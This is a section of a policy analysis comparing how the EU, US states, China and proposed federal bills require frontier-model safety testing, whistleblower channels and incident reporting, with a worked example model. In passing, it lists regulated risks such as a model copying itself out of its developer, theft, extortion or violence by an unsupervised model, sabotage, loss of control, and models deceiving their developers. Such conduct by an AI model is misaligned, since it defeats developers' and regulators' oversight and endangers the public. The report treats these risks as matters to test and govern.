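Chinese enforcement is much more frequent and mostly affects smaller products. In August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. In 2024, after an AI writing website produced prohibited content, officials in Chongqing warned its operator and suspended the site's text generation for 15 days.

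In June 2025, the CAC reported that the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. The campaign targeted unfiled services, but also tools for faking nude images and cloning voices without consent, so the total overstates how many providers had skipped filing. The filing rules do not require developers to test for weapons or loss-of-control risks, so none of these cases shows that Chinese regulators punish developers for failing to do so.

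### How breaches come to light

Anyone can see that a Californian developer has released a model without a transparency report, or that a Chinese chatbot displays no filing number. But if a developer skips a trial, or runs it with 40 people instead of 100, there is no public sign of it. Regulators depend on incident reports, auditors, customers or the company's own staff to find out.

Developers sometimes notify regulators themselves. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so the Commission did not have to rely on the press for information about it.

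The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider. They must give their names and enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. A bank using Model B could easily show that it had not received the technical documents it was owed, but it would struggle to show that the biology trial was faulty without having the results.

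#### Whistleblowers in the EU

The AI Office opened a reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model provider can report in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The law did not protect them from retaliation for the first eight months, a gap Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch. Protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive began on 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) had announced.

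The directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. An outside tester in Paris who learned that the developer had altered the results of the novice trial could therefore report it and be protected.

#### Whistleblowers in the US states

SB 53's own protection is narrower, covering only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

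Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform directors at least once a quarter. Other employees, such as a salesperson who sees a false statement about Model B, can rely on California's general labour law if they report a breach of a state or federal rule.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law provides much of the missing protection and covers individual contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Illinois's protections for AI workers take effect in January 2027.

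#### Whistleblowers in China and Britain

China's Interim Measures let users report a service to the authorities, and the Cybersecurity Law requires officials to keep the identity of people who report threats to network security confidential. Since 2019, national guidance has also encouraged rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations. These rules are better suited to reporting a chatbot that a company has not filed with the authorities than to reporting a dangerous capability, because an engineer who found such a capability might not be able to name a rule the company had broken.

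British workers have a similar difficulty. The general whistleblowing law protects them if they disclose a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Because there is no testing duty to cite, an engineer would have to rely on the second ground and show that they reasonably believed the danger existed.

#### Reports across borders

Europe's whistleblower protections are considerably weaker because the main American developers employ most of their safety staff outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office anonymously. But if the company identified and dismissed that engineer, the EU directive would probably not help in a Californian court, because it works through the national laws of member states. California's general whistleblower protection covers only breaches of American rules. The engineer would be safer reporting the same facts to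 California's Attorney General, if those facts also showed a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk.

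## Running one testing programme for several regimes

A developer can meet most of its Western duties with one set of tests if it designs them around the most demanding rule and writes a separate report for each authority. The Chinese content tests need their own questions, data samples and pass marks, so the developer has to run them separately.

### From a list of duties to one evidence file

Model B's developer starts by listing every duty, with its trigger, deadline, recipient and the company in the group that must perform it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) covers part of this list, summarising the EU Code and California's SB 53 by topic for laboratory staff. New York and Illinois still need their own entries, and the guide notes that New York requires a more detailed framework than California.

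The developer then follows the strictest version of each duty. On security, SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and to do what it describes. The Code also requires protection against insiders and non-state attackers, and it counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. The developer can describe the security measures it uses to meet the Code in California too. For records, the longest period depends on the model. If Model B stays in use for seven years, the Illinois period for audit reports, which runs for five years after deployment stops, ends later than the EU's ten-year period.

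Some duties cover different risks, so they can't be ranked by strictness. For example, SB 53 covers theft by an unsupervised model and the Code covers mass persuasion, so the developer has to test for both.

Copying the strictest rule into a joint framework also creates a legal risk, because California can penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework even if SB 53 didn't require that promise. If the developer promises outside testers 20 business days with every model, as the Code recommends, giving them 15 could violate California law. The developer can reduce that risk by stating which promises it makes only under the Code.

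Next, the developer designs each test to produce the evidence needed under every law. In the biology trial, the comparison group should use a search engine but no chatbot, because SB 53 does not count other foundation models as public sources. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a similar baseline, comparing novices who have the model with novices who have the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The cyber test needs two parts, one in which Model B attacks a simulated network alone and one in which it helps a moderately skilled person.

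All the results go into one evidence file. Each entry records the exact model version, the date, the safeguards in place, the participants, the raw results and the test's known weaknesses. The EU model report uses almost all of this, the US transparency report summarises part of it, and the Illinois auditor can inspect the entries. Anyone who includes a result in a report, such as a 25-percentage-point gain among novices, has to cite its entry, and a colleague checks the figure against it.

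| Work on Model B | Regimes that require it |
|---|---|
| Biology trial, tests for unsupervised cyberattack and loss of control | EU Code and all three states |
| Tests of help for human attackers, manipulation study, search for further risks | EU Code |
| Tests for theft, extortion and violence by an unsupervised model | All three states; EU Code if the developer's own search identifies a systemic risk |
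| Tests by outside evaluators | EU Code; the states require only disclosure |
| Compliance audit | Illinois |
| Content questions, refusal tests, training-data samples | China |

A single test run cannot meet both Chinese and Western requirements, because refusals hide the capabilities that Western testers want to measure, while Chinese assessors count the refusals themselves. The teams testing for each can share the software that submits questions and stores answers, but they need different questions. The team testing for China also needs people who can judge answers against the 31 risks in China's filing standard.

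### Signing the Code, part of it or none of it

The main choice in the EU is whether to sign the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list.

| Company | What it signed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | All three chapters | The Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code |
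| xAI | Safety and security only | The same for safety; xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way |
| Meta | Nothing | Meta must show compliance in another way for all its duties |

OpenAI made its signature conditional on the EU's AI Board approving the text, according to OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. For testing, xAI is therefore in the same position as the full signatories.

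A company that does not sign the Code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the Code's, so the company may still have to work through the Code line by line. The Commission also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

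Meta's published work shows what a gap analysis might have to cover. Meta refused to sign the Code but still tested its Muse Spark model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the tests found that the model would probably reach Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological dangers without safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection before releasing it. But Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The Code also names manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, so Meta would need to show that it handles those risks elsewhere or justify leaving them out.

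Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories to the EU code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission has said it will not necessarily treat new signatories as in breach if they need time to put every measure in place. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether signatories get the lighter treatment they were promised. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, although both had signed in full. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission would probably have asked about serious incidents whether or not the companies had signed. It has not yet imposed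 any fines that could be compared.

Signing the Code is the better choice for Model B's developer. It already needs most of the tests for the US states, and the Code sets out what the AI Office expects. Without signing, it might avoid the outside evaluation, which the Act itself does not require, but it would have to defend that omission without knowing what the Office would accept. A developer that strongly objects to one chapter can sign only part of the Code, as xAI did.

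### How developers combine several laws in one document

OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, is the clearest example of one document used for two regimes. It is the company's statutory framework in California and the public summary of its EU safety framework. Its definition of "systemic" risk covers both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. Its four risk categories closely follow the Code, and OpenAI has added SB 53's list of crimes by an unsupervised model to the loss-of-control category.

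Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk. This is sensible because each authority needs a company it can hold to account, but the Irish directors can only oversee that risk if engineers in the United States give them the evidence in time.

One weak point in the joint text is that OpenAI refers to incidents with more than 50 fatalities, whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together. This may not matter in practice, because OpenAI's definition is broad enough to include other severe harm, but staff who relied on the number alone could miss an attack that killed ten people and injured 200.

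Manipulation is a larger gap. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for all four named risks. OpenAI gives three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign that uses thousands of accounts, which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides before release that the risk is acceptable. The full framework that the AI Office receives may include more detail.

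OpenAI says the framework should meet the baseline requirements of "various frontier AI laws", but does not name New York or Illinois. It published the text before Illinois enacted its statute. The company will need to check the framework against New York's more detailed requirements before January 2027.

xAI changed its document to fit the Code. The version by xAI (2025), dated 30 December, declared that it complied with SB 53, which took effect two days later. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) takes its terminology from the Code, covers all four named risks and makes an acceptable result a condition of release.

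Anthropic made a similar addition. When it introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). The company uses the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go further.

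OpenAI likewise keeps its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside its legal compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Separating the two lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one legally binding. It also means that the strictest commitments may be in the document that is hardest for California to enforce. The compliance framework is the better guide to what a company must do.

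Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which offers sample wording based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that the wording may not fully comply with either, so a company that copied it would still need to write its own thresholds and check them against the law.

### What is known about the cost

There appears to be no sound public measurement of what a frontier developer spends on these duties. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated compliance costs of about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, largely by pricing the working time involved. The Commission was proposing the law and had an interest in a modest figure. More importantly, lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later, so the estimate does not cover a novice trial or a month of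 outside testing.

Other possible sources are no better guides to what companies will spend. Fiscal analyses of US state bills normally estimate what a law will cost the state. The Illinois audit has no market price yet because the duty does not begin until 2028. Staff numbers at the AI Office measure the regulator's capacity, not the companies' workload.

Companies and officials make general claims that suit their positions. The Commission, which wants companies to sign the Code, says it reduces administrative burden. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, describes the bill's requirements as achievable practices that responsible laboratories already follow. xAI, which would have to comply with the rules it criticises, says they harm innovation. None of the three gives a cost figure to support its claim.

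The delay in the EU's digital omnibus applies to high-risk systems, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, so it did not reduce the cost of testing Model B. A developer that also sells recruitment software gets more time only for that product.

### Whether overlap is a heavy burden

The complaint about overlap combines two burdens on developers. They have to report the same facts several times, and they have to run extra tests to produce information that only one regime requires.

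Duplicated paperwork looks manageable for Model B. The three states require nearly the same transparency report, so one carefully written public document can probably serve all of them. The developer must also renew its Illinois disclosure statement every year, notify the Commission and, after an incident, report to several authorities by different deadlines. Incident reports are the hardest part because staff must complete them while still investigating what happened.

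The extra testing will probably raise costs, because manipulation studies, outside evaluators and Chinese content tests all need people, time and access to the model. Merging forms would not remove that cost. A government could remove it only by dropping the test or accepting less evidence, so a developer that objects to the cost is objecting to the duty itself.

The size of the company matters even more. If a compliance team needs 20 people at $300,000 each, it costs $6 million a year. That is 0.3% of the example developer's $2 billion revenue, but 20% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $30 million.

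But such a start-up would rarely face much overlap. If its model were the size of Model A, the US state laws would not apply, and even with a larger model its low revenue would exempt it from most of their duties. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, all from OpenAI and xAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU presumes systemic risk but the states do not. Anthropic's later disclosure makes such estimates less reliable, but the broad pattern is probably right. Companies near the EU threshold mainly face one demanding Western regime, and those that face the full overlap can afford to comply.

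The EU's threshold may still cover more companies than the Code's drafters wanted. Soder and Prović report that the drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time, and they put the number of models above the threshold in July 2025 at about 33. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. A small provider just above the threshold has the best case for relief, and the Code does let small companies comply in simpler ways.

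#### Whether developers already do the work

Supporters of the laws reply, with good evidence, that the duties mostly record what leading developers were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and says these frameworks served as a foundation for the EU and US rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with the Code's safety measures and, according to CSIS, finds a great deal of alignment. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says the company had tested its models extensively and published system cards for years.

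But a written policy is weaker evidence than a completed test. CSIS also cites a 2025 assessment in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four may need to do a lot of new work to meet the duties.

Manipulation is a new risk category even for some leading developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Google DeepMind's framework covered it, but OpenAI's tracked categories at the time were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The reply is therefore strong for the US laws and the largest developers, weaker for the Code's requirements on manipulation and outside testing, and irrelevant to China's content tests.

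If companies would do the work anyway, it is unclear what the laws achieve. Anthropic argues that a statute stops developers from quietly abandoning good practices when competition grows. Its own decision to drop its commitment to pause makes that concern look reasonable, although SB 53 also lets developers revise the frameworks it requires.

### Where a joint programme can go wrong

#### One definition of a modified model

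A developer that wants a single rule for when a changed model needs new tests cannot rely on the EU's one-third rule, which decides when another company that modifies Model B becomes a provider itself. If Model B's own developer used that rule, it could add a round of reinforcement learning equal to 5% of the original compute, make the model far better at finding software flaws, and conclude that no new tests were needed. But the Code would require it to reassess the risk. California might also require a new transparency report, depending on the developer's framework, and Chinese officials might expect a new filing if the public chatbot used the new weights.

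Keeping a single log of changes, with a separate decision for each regime, works better than treating any change to the weights as a new model. That rule would make staff write many reports about minor updates, and it would miss a powerful new tool that leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI's framework goes some way towards separate decisions by limiting its rule on updating model reports to models that the EU Act covers.

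#### Reports that contradict each other

If a developer's US transparency report gave only the 3-point gain that novices made with Model B's filters on, it would be inconsistent with an EU report that also gave the 25-point gain they made with the filters off. The developer should publish both figures and state the conditions of each test.

Reports can also become inconsistent later. If someone defeats the filters four months after release, the developer has to update its EU report, but the public report may still describe the filters as effective. Adding a dated correction would keep the public report accurate, even where US state law does not clearly require one.

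#### One faulty test behind every report

Running each test once saves money, but any error then goes to every regulator. Even a well-run trial can miss a real danger by chance. With 50 people in each group and true success rates of 25% and 50%, the biology trial has about a 24% chance of failing to find a statistically significant difference. Two independent trials would both miss it about 6% of the time, so some repetition is worth paying for. The developer can run the trial itself, have the Code's outside evaluators repeat it with new participants and their own test problems, and put both results in the evidence file, noting any disagreement between them.

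## Legal attempts to make the regimes fit together

A developer can run one set of tests for several regimes, but only governments can remove a legal duty. They have gone furthest in copying each other's statutes. They have also tried accepting compliance with another authority's rule as compliance with their own, overriding US state laws at the federal level, and negotiating internationally.

### How much the rules already agree

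CSIS compared nine frameworks and found agreement on how to govern frontier models but not on what to govern. The nine are six state bills (the three enacted laws, the vetoed SB 1047, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts), the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and an Anthropic proposal. All nine call for a safety framework, some publication of it, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protecting the model's weights.

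The regimes differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. The Michigan bill, for instance, would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, from developers that had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months. The US bills define only very large disasters as catastrophic, while the Code's list of serious incidents includes a single death.

SB 53 and the Code agree mostly on broad topics. Both provide for publication and risk assessment, but they differ on how much the public sees and on whether to test for manipulation. A developer can therefore use the same document outline for both and still have to run different tests.

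None of the nine frameworks is Chinese. Adding China's filing rules would end the consensus, because they don't require a safety framework.

### Copying another state's law

New York's original RAISE bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. It set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths. The governor's amendments replaced these definitions with California's and added loss of control to the list of dangers. Illinois used the same definitions.

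CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final text of SB 53 became a benchmark and other bills quickly came to resemble it. The pending Massachusetts bill follows the same pattern. Legislators find copying attractive because they don't have to negotiate with another government, and the companies have already accepted the wording elsewhere.

The main remaining differences are the Illinois audit, penalty sizes, whistleblower protections and incident reporting deadlines. The enacted Illinois law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although CSIS gives the usual deadline as 15 days.

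Copied laws can also diverge after they pass, because each legislature can amend its own statute and courts in three states may interpret the same sentence differently. Copying also spreads weaknesses. California has no power to designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, and neither New York nor Illinois added one. New York's clause on distilled models might have covered some of these models. CSIS makes a fair argument that naming one technique would soon have made the law outdated, but the amendments removed the clause without replacing it.

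### Accepting compliance with another rule

SB 53 contains a narrow equivalence clause that covers only incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal rule counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it breaks that rule.

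California's clause has had no practical effect because there is no federal reporting rule for frontier models that the state could designate. Any similar clause in New York or Illinois would have no effect for the same reason. Designating a rule would not remove any tests either, since California would still require a developer following that rule to write a framework, assess its models and publish transparency reports.

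OpenAI asked for much more in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature did not go that far, and there were good reasons to refuse. An agreement with CAISI doesn't produce a public report, and the EU model report is confidential. If either counted as compliance in California, the public would learn less about Model B.

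The EU's rules for general-purpose models have no clause that accepts compliance with a foreign testing law. The AI Act does let assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU certify high-risk AI systems. A similar arrangement could work for the biology trial, since the EU and California want to learn the same thing from it. They could agree on minimum sample sizes and on what counts as an independent evaluator, and each could then accept a trial that met those standards. Each would still decide how much risk was acceptable.

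### Overriding state laws from Washington

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which lets them add to the federal duties. A ceiling would reduce the number of regimes a developer faces, while a floor would usually increase it.

#### Attempts without a federal standard

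In mid-2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal testing duty to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then tried to discourage state laws through a December 2025 executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

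A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The Supreme Court's pork ruling, described earlier, is another obstacle. The threat evidently did not deter legislators in Illinois, which enacted SB 315 seven months after the order.

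In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light-touch federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws. The recommendations do not change any obligations unless Congress acts on them.

The administration has since asked more of developers but still hasn't relied on a statute. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with the president on 29 September. The White House's Super Intelligence Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that complies might use the same firm for its first Illinois audit in 2028, but the federal deadline doesn't replace the Illinois duty.

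#### Bills that would replace state laws

The Great American AI Act was the first serious attempt to combine a federal standard with pre-emption of state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

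The draft borrowed heavily from the states, with some important changes in wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a catastrophe no longer had to come from a single incident, and that an event could be a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. Under the second change, the theft of Model B's weights could have been reportable before anyone was hurt. But the draft left out the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

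The legal scholar Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The advocacy group ARI prefers narrow, conditional pre-emption. It also argues that the government must at first provide independent assurance itself, because no private market for it exists yet.

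In July, Obernolte became the named sponsor of a revised bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it had three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report that included its risk assessments.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a framework, follow it and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
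- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

If Model B's developer had spent $3 billion on AI development over the three years, it would have been in the middle tier and would have needed an auditor but not a verification organisation.

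The July bill was stricter than the state laws in several ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk included help with developing a "cyber weapon", so a developer would probably have had to test how much Model B helped human attackers, which SB 53 does not require. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day. Over the four weeks of skipped testing in the earlier example, penalties could have canceled out the developer's entire $28 million gain.

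The Commerce Secretary could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90 days. Renewal would have required a new finding, and the developer could have challenged either order in court.

In exchange, states could not have imposed "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covered laws already in force, but the summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of its targets. States would have kept their generally applicable laws. These might have supported cases like the one Lau and colleagues mention, in which Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

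A more serious problem was that the bill authorised a new Commerce Department official to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it. If the bill had become law, only Congress could have extended the federal rules to capable models that fell below the threshold, such as those Anthropic disclosed in December. California probably could not have covered them itself.

A Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says it combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. By October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choice between the November election and the new Congress. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating one possible bill, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*,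 thought a deal was still a long way off.

#### The proposals of December 2026

Three newer proposals, by contrast, would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models.

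| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What a developer would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

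Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would probably require the fewest changes from Model B's developer, which already writes a framework for California. But the developer would need to give a verification organisation time with the model if it fell in a tier that required one.

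Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in another press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require Model B's developer to wait for a decision before releasing the model, as a chatbot provider in China must, but the federal review would cover dangerous capabilities rather than political content.

The SAFE AI Act would change the testing schedule most. Government evaluators would have to test Model B before staff started using it, which was planned for 120 days before release. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To show compliance, a developer would need to run comparable tests at regular points in training, which none of the state laws requires.

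Because stronger state laws would survive, none of the three would give the developer a single set of US rules. Illinois could still require its audit, and California could still require its public framework. It may also be hard to tell which law is stronger. A federal duty to send a full analysis within 15 days requires more detail than an Illinois report but allows more time, since Illinois requires only a short description within 72 hours. California's equivalence clause could help here if a new federal reporting rule met its conditions.

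Timing is another difficulty. Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects for stricter rules, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If it became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, eight months after the Illinois audit.

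### Agreement between countries

International agreements on testing have so far relied on cooperation. Neither the Bletchley declaration, which China also endorsed, nor the companies' Seoul commitments created a legal duty to test.

Government institutes have gone further in practice. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to cooperate on testing, and their institutes jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A wider network of institutes, which includes the EU but not China, has run joint exercises to see whether testers in different countries get the same results from the same model. Countries need this work before they can recognise each other's tests, because a regulator has no reason to accept a foreign result that its own staff can't reproduce. But it doesn't entitle a developer to skip a test, and the US government's 2026 request to see models before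 Britain did shows how easily cooperation can be interrupted.

The EU, Britain and the United States have also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits governments to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not prescribe a test for frontier models and leaves governments considerable freedom in how they apply that commitment to private companies.

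In 2026, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international monitoring body. The body could publish common methods and compare what governments learn, but it would need a treaty and supporting national laws to make Model B's developer hand over its results.

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The US and Chinese governments talk to each other about AI, and in November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No public agreement between the two countries requires developers to test models or lets developers use test results from one country in the other.

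A modest bilateral agreement might still be possible. Each government could promise to warn the other if testers found that a widely available model gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Neither would have to reveal its test questions or accept the other's rules on political speech. The main change for developers would be that a finding they reported in one country could prompt questions in the other.

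### Reasons to keep the regimes different

CSIS regards the states as test beds whose experiments should inform federal law. Audits will soon begin in Illinois, and officials in California and New York will then be able to see whether the auditors find breaches that those states missed. A federal ceiling on state regulation in 2025 would have prevented this experiment. Legislators will learn from the audits only if the published reports contain enough detail to compare.

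Local risks are a weaker argument for separate tests when the dangers are most severe. Countries reasonably differ over speech, privacy and discrimination, so their content tests will differ too. But an engineered pathogen is equally dangerous in Chicago and Paris, so Illinois has no local reason to require its own version of the biology trial.

Different rules also make it less likely that every jurisdiction makes the same mistake. The three states and the July FRONTIER Act all use the same compute threshold, and some of Anthropic's most advanced models fall below it. The EU's rules probably still cover those models. If the EU had copied California's rules, those models might have escaped mandatory testing in both the EU and the United States. Americans benefit from safeguards that a developer adds after a test for the AI Office, provided the developer uses them in both markets.

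None of this justifies different forms and deadlines for the same incident. Filing three reports on one factory death does not make anyone more likely to notice a danger, and it takes engineers away from finding the cause. Governments could agree on a common incident form and a common rule for when the deadline starts to run without giving up their own tests, thresholds or powers to investigate.
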